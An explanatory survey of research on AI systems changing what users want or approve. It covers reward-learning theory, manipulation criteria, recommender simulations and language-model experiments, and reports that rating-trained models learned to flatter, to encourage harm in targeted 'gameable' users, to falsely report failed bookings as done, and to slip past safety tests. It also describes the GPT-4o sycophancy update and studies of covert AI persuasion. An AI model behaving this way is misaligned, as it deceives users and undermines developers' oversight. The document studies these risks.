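Stuart Armstrong, in *Pascal’s mugging in reward learning*, imagines an AI that can rewire a person's brain to make them follow whatever policy the AI chooses. The AI also tries to infer what the person wants from their behaviour, which has more than one explanation after the operation. The person may still want what they always wanted, but the operation has overridden it. Or they may be acting rationally on a preference to keep their old life if they are not rewired and to do exactly what they are now doing if they are.

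Almost anyone would choose the first explanation, but a careful learner still gives the other some probability. Suppose the AI could produce 10 units of value as measured by the person's ordinary preferences, or a million as measured by the preference that is easiest to satisfy after an operation. Leaving the person alone is worth 10 under both explanations. If operating is worth nothing by the ordinary preferences, its expected value is a million times the probability of the strange explanation. The AI therefore operates if that probability is above 1 in 100,000. Armstrong thinks putting the two preferences on a common scale might remove the problem, but he isn't sure this would always work.

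Defining "overriding" precisely might let us build an AI that avoids it. *Using the (p,R) model to detect over-writing human values* tries this on an example in which an AI can secretly inject someone with heroin. The person chooses more heroin if injected and a feast if not. The paper proposes measuring overriding by regret, the difference between the best the person could have done after the AI's action and what they actually do.

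- If the person cares about enjoyment, a feast is worth 1/2 and heroin 0. After the injection they could have had 1/2 and get 0, so the regret is 1/2 and the AI has overridden their preference.
- If they care about enjoyment without an injection but about pleasure after one, heroin is then worth 1, the most they could get. The regret is 0, and the AI should inject them because 1 is more than 1/2.

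The measure gives a sensible answer only after someone has decided what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the difficulty is general. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour fits any reward function, since the planner might ignore the reward function and simply produce that behaviour. Someone who eats cake every day may love cake, or may hate it and always fail to avoid it. Further observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because reversing both the reward function and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible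 one, and some absurd explanations are even simpler.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", which no observation can supply. One such assumption might be that brain surgery doesn't reveal what someone wanted all along. People seem to share these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. An AI without them can treat preferences as an unchangeable historical fact and still manipulate those preferences in practice, as *Heroin model* describes.

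People may also have no definite earlier preference to protect. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* cites a 1950 survey in which 36% of Americans agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. The figure was 73% when people were first asked whether American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to ask which answer showed these people's real values, because many of them had no settled view. An agent that chooses the order of the questions can then influence the answer without overriding a definite preference.

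### Preferences that change with the agent's actions

In the assistance game, the parameter θ describes what the human wants, and it stays fixed after being drawn at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets θ change. In its dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the agent takes an action a in state s while the person has parameters θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ and the person's next parameters are θ′. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that someone with parameters θ would give that step. In practice, θ covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences, since all of these affect the score.

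Designers can use any θ to rate any step, including a step at which the person has a different θ. For example, someone can object today to being manipulated next year, even if the manipulation would leave them happy. The model is therefore incomplete until the designers choose which θ to use for each step.

In the researchers' main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he goes back to his original views. These are his scores for each action:

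| Who gives the score | The AI does nothing | The AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his original views and the AI acts five times. The totals depend on whose scores count:

| Whose scores count | Nothing at every step | Conspiracy theories at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 50 | −500 |
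| Bob's at each moment | 50 | 300 |
| Bob's at the end | 50 | 500 |

If the AI judges plans by Bob's preferences at each moment, the best plan is to convert him, because he dislikes the first step but enjoys the other four. If it uses his final preferences, converting him is worthwhile even when it acts only once. Carroll and colleagues argue that some current training resembles these objectives. A recommender system trained on clicks learns from what the user wants at each moment. People who compare a language model's answers judge each answer after reading it, when it has already affected them.

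Planning less far ahead helps in Bob's case. Over two steps, conversion yields a total of 0 and doing nothing yields 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30. But an agent that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait, which gets more clicks now and leaves readers disillusioned later. An agent that looks further ahead may not show it.

Using Bob's initial preferences protects him here, and it is close to what a TI-ignoring agent does when it plans with its current reward function. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he meets the AI, an AI with this objective keeps him one, and pulls him back if he starts to change his mind. Maximising initial preferences can also make someone miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would hate being one. The AI pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even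 though he then scores every step at −10.

The table gives the best policy under each of eight objectives for Bob, for Derek, and for a reader whom the AI can show either news or clickbait.

| Objective | Who rates each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at that moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Clickbait only at the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | News |
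| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
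| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, if their preferences develop as they would have without the AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

ParetoUD allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Original Bob loses 110 each time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing, so the AI never shows him one.

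The last two objectives do well in all three examples, but a fourth shows their drawback. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives the same scores as original Bob, and energised Diana, who is glad of the nudges, gives the same scores as converted Bob. Any objective that depends only on these scores must treat the two cases alike, so one that keeps the AI from converting Bob also keeps it from nudging Diana. To treat them differently, the designers have to decide that energised Diana is a better judge than converted Bob.

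Someone who favours real-time preferences could accept the result for Bob, since he is happier most of the time. This argument requires his scores before and after the change to be on the same scale, which Carroll and colleagues consider doubtful. It also lets either version of Bob change the outcome by giving more extreme scores. Original Bob could score his first exposure at −1,000, which would make conversion a bad plan over five steps. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither version would have a reason to stop.

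Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. Designers can insist on benefits that every version of the person would recognise, but then the AI may do almost nothing. Or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. The examples are tiny and use invented scores, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The researchers are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh someone's past and future selves.

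### Four cases

A designer who chooses to judge the influence needs a criterion. The following cases are useful for testing the main candidates:

- A boy takes guitar lessons to play pop songs and finds Bach dull. His teacher plays him Bach and points out what to listen for, and after a year he loves it.
- A woman asks an assistant to find her a better job. It puts a pill in her coffee that makes her content with the job she has.
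- A man who likes reading about gardening joins a social network. Its feed earns reward for clicks and shows him steadily angrier political posts, and after a year he likes these best.
- A smoker asks a coaching program to help her stop wanting cigarettes, and to persist even if she tells it to give up. Six months later she no longer wants them.

Most people would presumably accept the teacher and the coach but object to the pill and the feed. None of the usual criteria reliably gives that result.

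| Criterion | Teacher | Pill | Feed | Coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person wanted the change beforehand | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| The person approves afterwards | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The person would have come to want the same without the agent | Fails | Fails | Depends on the comparison | Unclear |
| The person would approve on informed reflection | Probably passes | Unclear | Probably fails | Passes |
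| The influence works through reasons | Partly | Fails | Partly | Partly |
| The agent has no incentive or intent to cause the change | Fails | Fails | Passes if the change is a side effect | Fails |

### Asking before or after

The test of earlier preferences gives the wrong result for the teacher, since the boy had no wish to love Bach. A defender of the test could reply that the boy did want something more general, such as to get more out of music. But the man on the social network also wanted something more general, such as interesting things to read, and by his present standards he has it. Both changes would then pass the test, because a more general preference permits more changes.

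It also matters how much earlier the preference was held. In her second week without cigarettes, the smoker's most recent preference is for a cigarette and an end to the coaching. The coach passes only if her original request outranks this newer preference. Carroll and colleagues leave open a similar case, in which Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget what she said and order some. Holding people to their first request can prevent them from changing their minds for good reasons, which Ammann treats as a harm in its own right in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. She argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

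Later endorsement has the opposite fault, because all four people approve. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a version of it for "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options. Carroll and colleagues report that Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person is better off by their own judgement afterwards. This test works for a nudge that doesn't change the person's standards, such as a reminder to save for retirement. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge might pass only because it manipulated the person into different preferences. He suggests asking whether the person would approve both before and after the nudge.

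Pettigrew's version rules out the pill and the feed and allows the coach. It also rules out the teacher if the boy would have objected at the start, so it makes the same kind of error as ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a generalisation of it. A manipulator could still satisfy Pettigrew's version by working in two stages. If the assistant first persuaded the woman that ambition was pointless, she might then ask for the pill herself.

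Approval can mislead even if nobody has directly altered the person's mind. The philosopher Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses "adaptive preferences", which change without the person intending it, as when the fox in the fable can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The assistant could exploit this without a pill by hiding every good vacancy for a year. The woman might then conclude that she had never really wanted to leave. Her preference would be sincere, but a shortage of options would have caused it.

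Adaptation isn't always a bad sign, though, and some philosophers defend it. A footballer who takes up chess after an injury and comes to prefer it has also adapted to what is available. The difference seems to be that the injury really did rule out football, whereas the assistant created the shortage of jobs. The two people's present preferences don't show this difference, so we have to judge each preference by how it came about.

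Instead of choosing between earlier and later selves, one could give weight to both. Pettigrew proposes this for people who face decisions that will change what they value. Paul had argued that such decisions have no rational basis, because the standards for making them change along with the person. Pettigrew answers that people can decide by a weighted average of what their different selves value. In Bob's case, with five steps, let w be the weight on his original scores and 1 − w the weight on his converted scores. Then

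value of conversion = −500w + 500(1 − w)

value of doing nothing = 50w − 500(1 − w)

Conversion is better unless w is above about 0.65. The method gives an answer for every w, but someone still has to choose w, and that choice determines the answer. Carroll and colleagues add that people's plans may become inconsistent if they reassess the weights at each decision, and report that Paul wasn't convinced. Another question is whether a self that exists only because an AI created it should have any weight. Pettigrew's theory didn't need to answer this because he was writing about people who choose for themselves.

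### Without the agent, or on reflection

Another approach compares the person with how they would have been if the agent had never acted. Learning from counterfactual feedback uses a similar comparison to set an agent's objective. As a test of influence, this comparison rules out the pill, but it also rules out the teacher, since the boy would otherwise have gone on finding Bach dull. The result for the coach is unclear, because the smoker, left alone, would presumably have gone on wanting cigarettes and wanting not to want them.

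How we judge the feed depends on what "without the agent" means. If the man had never joined a social network, he would probably still be reading about gardening. If he had joined a rival with a similar feed, he might be just as angry. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, mention random recommendations and posts in date order as other possible baselines. They also point out that people's views might become more polarised without the system, and a change isn't good just because it happened unassisted. Defenders can reply that the comparison is meant to stop the agent from choosing people's preferences, not to identify the best ones, and that a rough baseline may be enough for that.

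Informed reflection sets a higher standard. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. The smoker would surely still want to stop, and the man would probably be unhappy to learn how the feed had chosen his reading. The pill is harder to judge. Before taking it, the woman would presumably refuse on reflection, but afterwards she might learn everything about the trick, think it over calmly and still be glad. The standard doesn't specify whether her reflection before or after the pill should count.

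It also assumes that people can get the information without changing. To know what Bach's music is like for someone who loves it, the boy may have to come to love it himself. Paul calls such an experience transformative. If the boy does have to change in this way, only his later self can have full information.

Nobody can put a person into this ideal state, so an AI would have to predict what they would want there. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to that prediction too, because an AI can't tell from a person's behaviour which of their habits are mistakes that reflection would correct. Even choosing a calm, sober judge favours some preferences over others. Armstrong notes that people will probably be sober when they decide whether their drunken behaviour shows their true values.

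An AI that helps a person reflect can influence the result. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, observes that most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation but object strongly to brainwashing. No human can rewrite most people's goals by talking to them for ten minutes, but a sufficiently capable AI might, and such a conversation would amount to brainwashing. People who say they are happy to talk to such an AI may be assuming that a conversation can't change their goals this way.

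### Reasons and pressure

Many philosophers judge an influence by how it works. On one common view, which Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper reports, manipulation bypasses a person's reason, while persuasion gives them something to think about. On this view the pill is wrong whatever the woman says afterwards, which avoids the main fault of using later endorsement as the test.

The other cases are less clear. The teacher gives the boy some reasons, but repetition and the teacher's own enthusiasm probably account for much of the change. The coach might show the smoker photographs of diseased lungs. The smoker already knows the risks, so the photographs work on her feelings, yet few people would call them manipulative. The feed may show the man only true reports. If it selects only the infuriating ones, it still gives him reasons of a kind, much as a list of real plane crashes can persuade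 someone not to fly.

A defender of the criterion can answer that reasons needn't be arguments. When the teacher plays Bach, the boy hears the music he is judging, and he can still decide it is dull. The pill makes the woman content with her job without showing her anything about it. On this view, the feed is at fault because it withholds whatever would calm the man down. That seems right, but every teacher and every feed has to leave most things out, so the defender now has to explain which omissions are fair.

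A related test asks whether the influence is hidden. According to the philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors, this is the main thing that separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. The 2023 paper also considers covertness a likely requirement. Influence that people know about is persuasion if they agree to it and coercion if they don't. The coach passes easily, since the smoker asked for the coaching. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) gives guilt trips as a counterexample, because the victim may know what is happening. The paper still treats covertness as a good proxy, because more hidden influence will on average mean more manipulation.

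AI systems may fail the test too easily. Most users don't know how a recommender system chooses what they see, and even its designers may not fully understand it, so nearly all of its influence is hidden in some sense. Asking users whether they noticed anything is unreliable, partly because the question may prompt them to say yes.

Testing only whether the influence was harmful, and ignoring the process, still requires the fixed standard that was missing in the first place. The 2023 paper cites a definition on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. This works for a broken leg. For a changed preference, "better off" has to mean better by someone's standards, and the contented woman is better off by hers.

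### Incentive and intent

The last criterion is whether the agent has an incentive or intent to cause the change. Carroll and colleagues say an AI has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the change serves an objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind.

Intent distinguishes planned manipulation from accidental manipulation. An untrained system still trying random actions might manipulate someone once and never do it again. Intent is hard to measure, however, because a neural network doesn't store its goals where anyone can read them. One possible test is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose angry posts got the same number of clicks from the man today but no longer affected his tastes. If the feed would then have chosen other posts, the effect on his tastes was part of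 why it chose the angry ones.

If the feed would have chosen the same posts, it passes this criterion while doing just as much damage. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests two ways to hold someone responsible in such cases. Courts could attribute the designer's intent to the system, or they could ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do for negligence. Both seem reasonable for assigning blame, but a designer also needs to know which changes are harmful in order to prevent them.

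The criterion also rules out teaching and coaching, which are both meant to change what someone likes. Some researchers accept this and treat all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply in the 2023 paper that such a strict rule would forbid a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn, since its purpose is to change what they believe. They think people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them more interested in mathematics. They also suggest asking users what they would like to want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, though a company may not like the answers.

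Even if incentives are a poor definition of manipulation, designers may be able to remove them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by marking part of the world as "delicate". A delicate state is one for which it is hard to say what would be good, and which an agent could easily harm by acting on it deliberately. Political beliefs are an example. The agent then earns reward only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. At each decision, it chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of

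U(a, Z_d),

where U is the total reward and Z_d is the value that the delicate state would have had under some default action d. The other effects of a count as usual. Since Z_d doesn't depend on a, the agent has nothing to gain by changing the delicate state.

In the paper's illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way would give 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets 10. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate, the agent evaluates its plans as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does. Under that assumption, pushing doesn't clear the path, so the agent takes the long way. This keeps the agent from moving the person on purpose, but it doesn't make the agent try to protect them. If the person falls in, or the agent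 knocks them in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. They assumed that users became more interested in whatever they saw. Marking users' interests as delicate slowed the drift in those interests but didn't stop it, and recommendations remained about as accurate. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that an agent with no reason to change it is unlikely to do harm by accident. The researchers say this is hard to prove, and it may not be true of someone's taste in news. If the posts that interest the man most also make him angrier, a feed with no incentive to change him could do so anyway.

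The designers must also observe the delicate state, choose a default and map the causal paths, all of which are difficult for states of mind. They must choose which states to mark as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. Suppose the smoker has asked the coach to reduce her cravings, and the coach earns reward for each day she goes without a cigarette. If the designers mark her cravings as delicate, the coach still has an incentive to hide her cigarettes but no longer has one to reduce her cravings. If they leave the cravings unmarked because of her request, the coach has an incentive to reduce them by any means that works, including putting a pill in her coffee.

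## Evidence that AI systems change what users want or approve

Suppose a woman uses an assistant for three months, and her ratings of its answers go up although the answers are no more useful. There are three possible explanations:

- She gives a higher rating for the same service, for example because the assistant now flatters her.
- Her beliefs have changed. She may think the assistant booked her flight when the booking failed.
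- Her preferences have changed. She knows what she knew before, but she now likes short, reassuring answers better than thorough ones.

To tell these apart, researchers could ask her to rate some of the assistant's early answers again. If she rates them the same, she probably hasn't changed, and the new answers are just more flattering. If she rates them higher, the researchers could correct any false beliefs and ask once more. Ratings that fall back would suggest that her beliefs had changed, while ratings that stay high would suggest that her preferences had. The main studies so far have each measured only part of this.

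### Simulated users

The early evidence came from simulated recommender systems, partly because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) simulates a news recommender that predicts which type of article a user will click. When a user sees an article at the top of the page, users of that type become more interested in its topic. Users also return more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. The recommender learns only from its latest prediction, so it isn't directly rewarded for making users more predictable later.

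The researchers then ran 20 recommenders in parallel. Every ten steps, they replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Predictions became more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Selection could favour recommenders whose users had become easy to predict, even though no recommender had learned to plan ahead.

A simpler game in the same paper shows how this can happen. At each step, an agent can take an extra 0.5 reward, which reduces its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that learns only from its immediate reward should always take the 0.5, and agents trained without selection did. With selection, agents often learned to decline it, because those that had declined it earlier were doing better when the researchers compared them.

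The researchers built the news simulation so that users' interests would change under any training method, then tested whether selection would increase that change. Selection increased it only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The increase also depended on the mix of users changing faster than each user's interests.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a system that recommends political content. When trained by Q-learning, the system consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more reliably. They also explain why designers can't easily remove the incentive by changing what the system records. For example, Alice and Bob might both click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares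 about politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system would have identical records for them, but Alice would be more likely to click on an article about national politics. Users' opinions therefore affect the reward even when the system doesn't record them.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The researchers also trained a long-horizon version whose objective included how well its recommendations suited users' initial preferences and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows how much value users got from the items they chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

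| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with the broader objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement by shifting users toward preferences that made their choices less random. Judged by users' original preferences, those choices had slightly negative value. The short-sighted system shifted users in the same direction, but less far. The system that best served users' initial preferences also planned ahead, so planning ahead was harmful only with the wrong objective.

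These results depend heavily on the assumed model of the user. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and some preferences produce more engagement than others. If either assumption were false, the recommender would have much less to gain from changing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a system trained by reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that real settings may differ. All three simulations tracked changes in preferences or opinions, but only in simulated users whose responses the researchers had programmed.

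### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments can test whether feeds change real users' attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reviews two large experiments from 2023 on Meta's platforms. Nyhan and colleagues showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, and Guess and colleagues showed users less reshared content. Neither change made users' attitudes measurably less polarised.

The true effects may be larger than these experiments suggest. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that the estimates are probably biased towards zero, because they assume that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else. But someone with an altered feed still talks to people who have the ordinary one and reads what they post. The ordinary feed therefore has some influence on both groups, which makes the difference between them smaller.

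Turning off a curated feed may not undo its effects. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, who assigned active users to either the platform's curated feed or a chronological one. Switching to the chronological feed had no significant effect on partisanship or hostility towards the other side. Users of the curated feed had begun to follow conservative activists and kept following them after the switch, so their chronological feeds still contained accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

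*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms, four of them designed specifically to reduce polarisation, on 9,386 social media users in 2024. Three of the ten outcomes chosen in advance showed statistically significant effects. Polarisation fell, and positive experiences on the platform and time spent there also changed. Ranking can therefore affect how people feel about political opponents, at least when designers aim for this.

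Most of these experiments measured political attitudes, which mix beliefs with preferences. Someone may turn against a party because they have learned something about its record or because they now care about different issues. People's choices of which accounts to follow on X are closer to a preference for content. But even a clear change in those choices wouldn't show that a recommender had learned to change them in order to raise later engagement, which is what the simulations were about.

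### Language models trained on simulated ratings

In 2024, Williams and colleagues studied how training on user feedback changes a language model. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and used other language models to play the users and rate the conversations. In each round, they trained the model on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then used the new version to generate more. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings they tested.

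| Setting | What the model learned to do | Effect this would have on a real user |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage it | A higher rating for worse advice |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Say that the booking succeeded, or cast doubt on the trip | A false belief, or a lost wish to travel |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks | A false belief about the risks, and possibly a new habit |
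| A user asks a political question | Agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view | A higher rating for a less honest answer |

The third setting comes closest to preference change, but it is also the least realistic. The researchers programmed the simulated users to enjoy the harmful choice and then rate the rest of the conversation more highly. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but they think a model could learn to single out the few people who would react this way.

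Experiments in the therapy setting tested this kind of targeting by making only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful advice could win a good rating from them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It recognised gameable users from background details, such as being described as easily convinced by their therapist. It also targeted them when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

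Suppose 2% of users give a thumbs-up only to encouragement and the other 98% only to honest advice. A model that is honest with everyone earns a thumbs-up 98% of the time, while one that can tell the two groups apart can earn one every time. The improvement is only two percentage points, but honest advice to the gameable 2% always gets a bad rating, so training pushes the model away from honesty in those conversations.

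Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. With 2% of users gameable, the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from those of the original model. When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so someone looking for an open admission of bad intent would rarely have found one. (A model's written reasoning may not show how it actually reached its answer.)

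The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix in data from ordinary safety training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the safety tests. A developer who relied on those scores could have thought the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Users may never suspect this persuasion, although they would eventually discover that a flight had not been booked.

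These experiments show that training can find and exploit a weakness in ratings if the weakness exists. They involved no real users, so nobody's mind changed. Williams and colleagues cite some evidence with real people from a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead evaluators about whether factual and coding answers were correct. Paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users in one respect, because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

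### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after releasing it to users. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI only partly blamed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings then probably amplified the problem. Memory also made flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The company didn't publish a comparison of otherwise identical models trained with and without the ratings, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

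Before release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the update, and the results suggested they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users had responded well. The trial measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in training. If users reward flattery, both training and the trial will favour a flattering model.

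The episode is good evidence that a model can win approval without giving better answers, but not that users' preferences changed, because OpenAI didn't report measuring what they wanted before and after. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block a release over flattery even if user trials went well.

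### Models told to persuade

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI systems can change people's minds when instructed to. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

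AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from the amount of information they give. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at noticing inaccurate ones. This suggests that many opinions changed because participants' beliefs about the facts changed, and that some of the new beliefs were false. But the researchers measured agreement with a policy, so they couldn't separate changes in belief from changes in preference.

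In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with the AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a fundraising firm. This is a change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether people cared more about the charity or had learned what their money could do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI conversations raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. The effects on actions and on attitudes were uncorrelated, so a measured change in opinion is a poor guide to what people will do.

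Most of the effect on opinion faded, but a single conversation can evidently have a small lasting effect. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported an earlier set of experiments in which 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

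These participants had agreed to take part in a study and usually talked for about 15 minutes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested conditions closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

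Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert figure combines how often the topic came up with how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. It therefore doesn't show that each covert argument was weak, but it is the relevant figure for estimating the effect of ordinary use. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

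Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every political campaign has access to AI systems, so if they were as persuasive in the world as in these studies, their effects should be visible by now. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve than influence in a study.

### Does training for approval use this ability?

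In the persuasion trials, researchers gave the models the aim of changing people's minds. Training for approval would have to produce that aim, or at least behaviour with the same effect. This will happen only if changing what users want or approve raises the ratings used in training, and the model tries such behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it.

Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against its users, which is unlikely to earn a thumbs-up. The models that Williams and colleagues trained on ratings learned to agree with users instead. Suppose agreeing earns a thumbs-up in 80% of conversations. Arguing earns one in only 50% of the first ten conversations, but it persuades the user and earns one in 90% of conversations after that. Arguing therefore earns three fewer thumbs-ups than agreeing in the first ten conversations and one more in every ten after that, so it takes 40 conversations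 to break even. A training method that optimizes each conversation separately would never take the later gain into account.

Such methods therefore favour flattery over slow changes in what people want. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of one or two exchanges. They also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges and didn't see significantly more harm, but they attribute this to unstable training. They expect manipulation to become more effective as long-horizon methods improve.

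Choosing between versions of a model could have a similar effect without any long-horizon training. If a company releases several versions and keeps the one whose users are most satisfied after three months, it does roughly what Krueger and colleagues did when they copied their best recommenders. The version it keeps could be one that made its users easier to please. It is unknown whether this has happened with a real assistant.

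A model also doesn't need to be good at arguing to exploit ratings. Williams and colleagues' small model did it by agreeing, encouraging and lying about bookings. Evidence that covert persuasion is weak on average is therefore only limited reassurance about training on ratings, especially if the model learns to single out a few users. If 2% of people shifted by 50 points and everyone else stayed the same, the average shift would be 1 point, the same as in Velez and colleagues' experiment. Their average doesn't rule this out, though it doesn't suggest that it happened.
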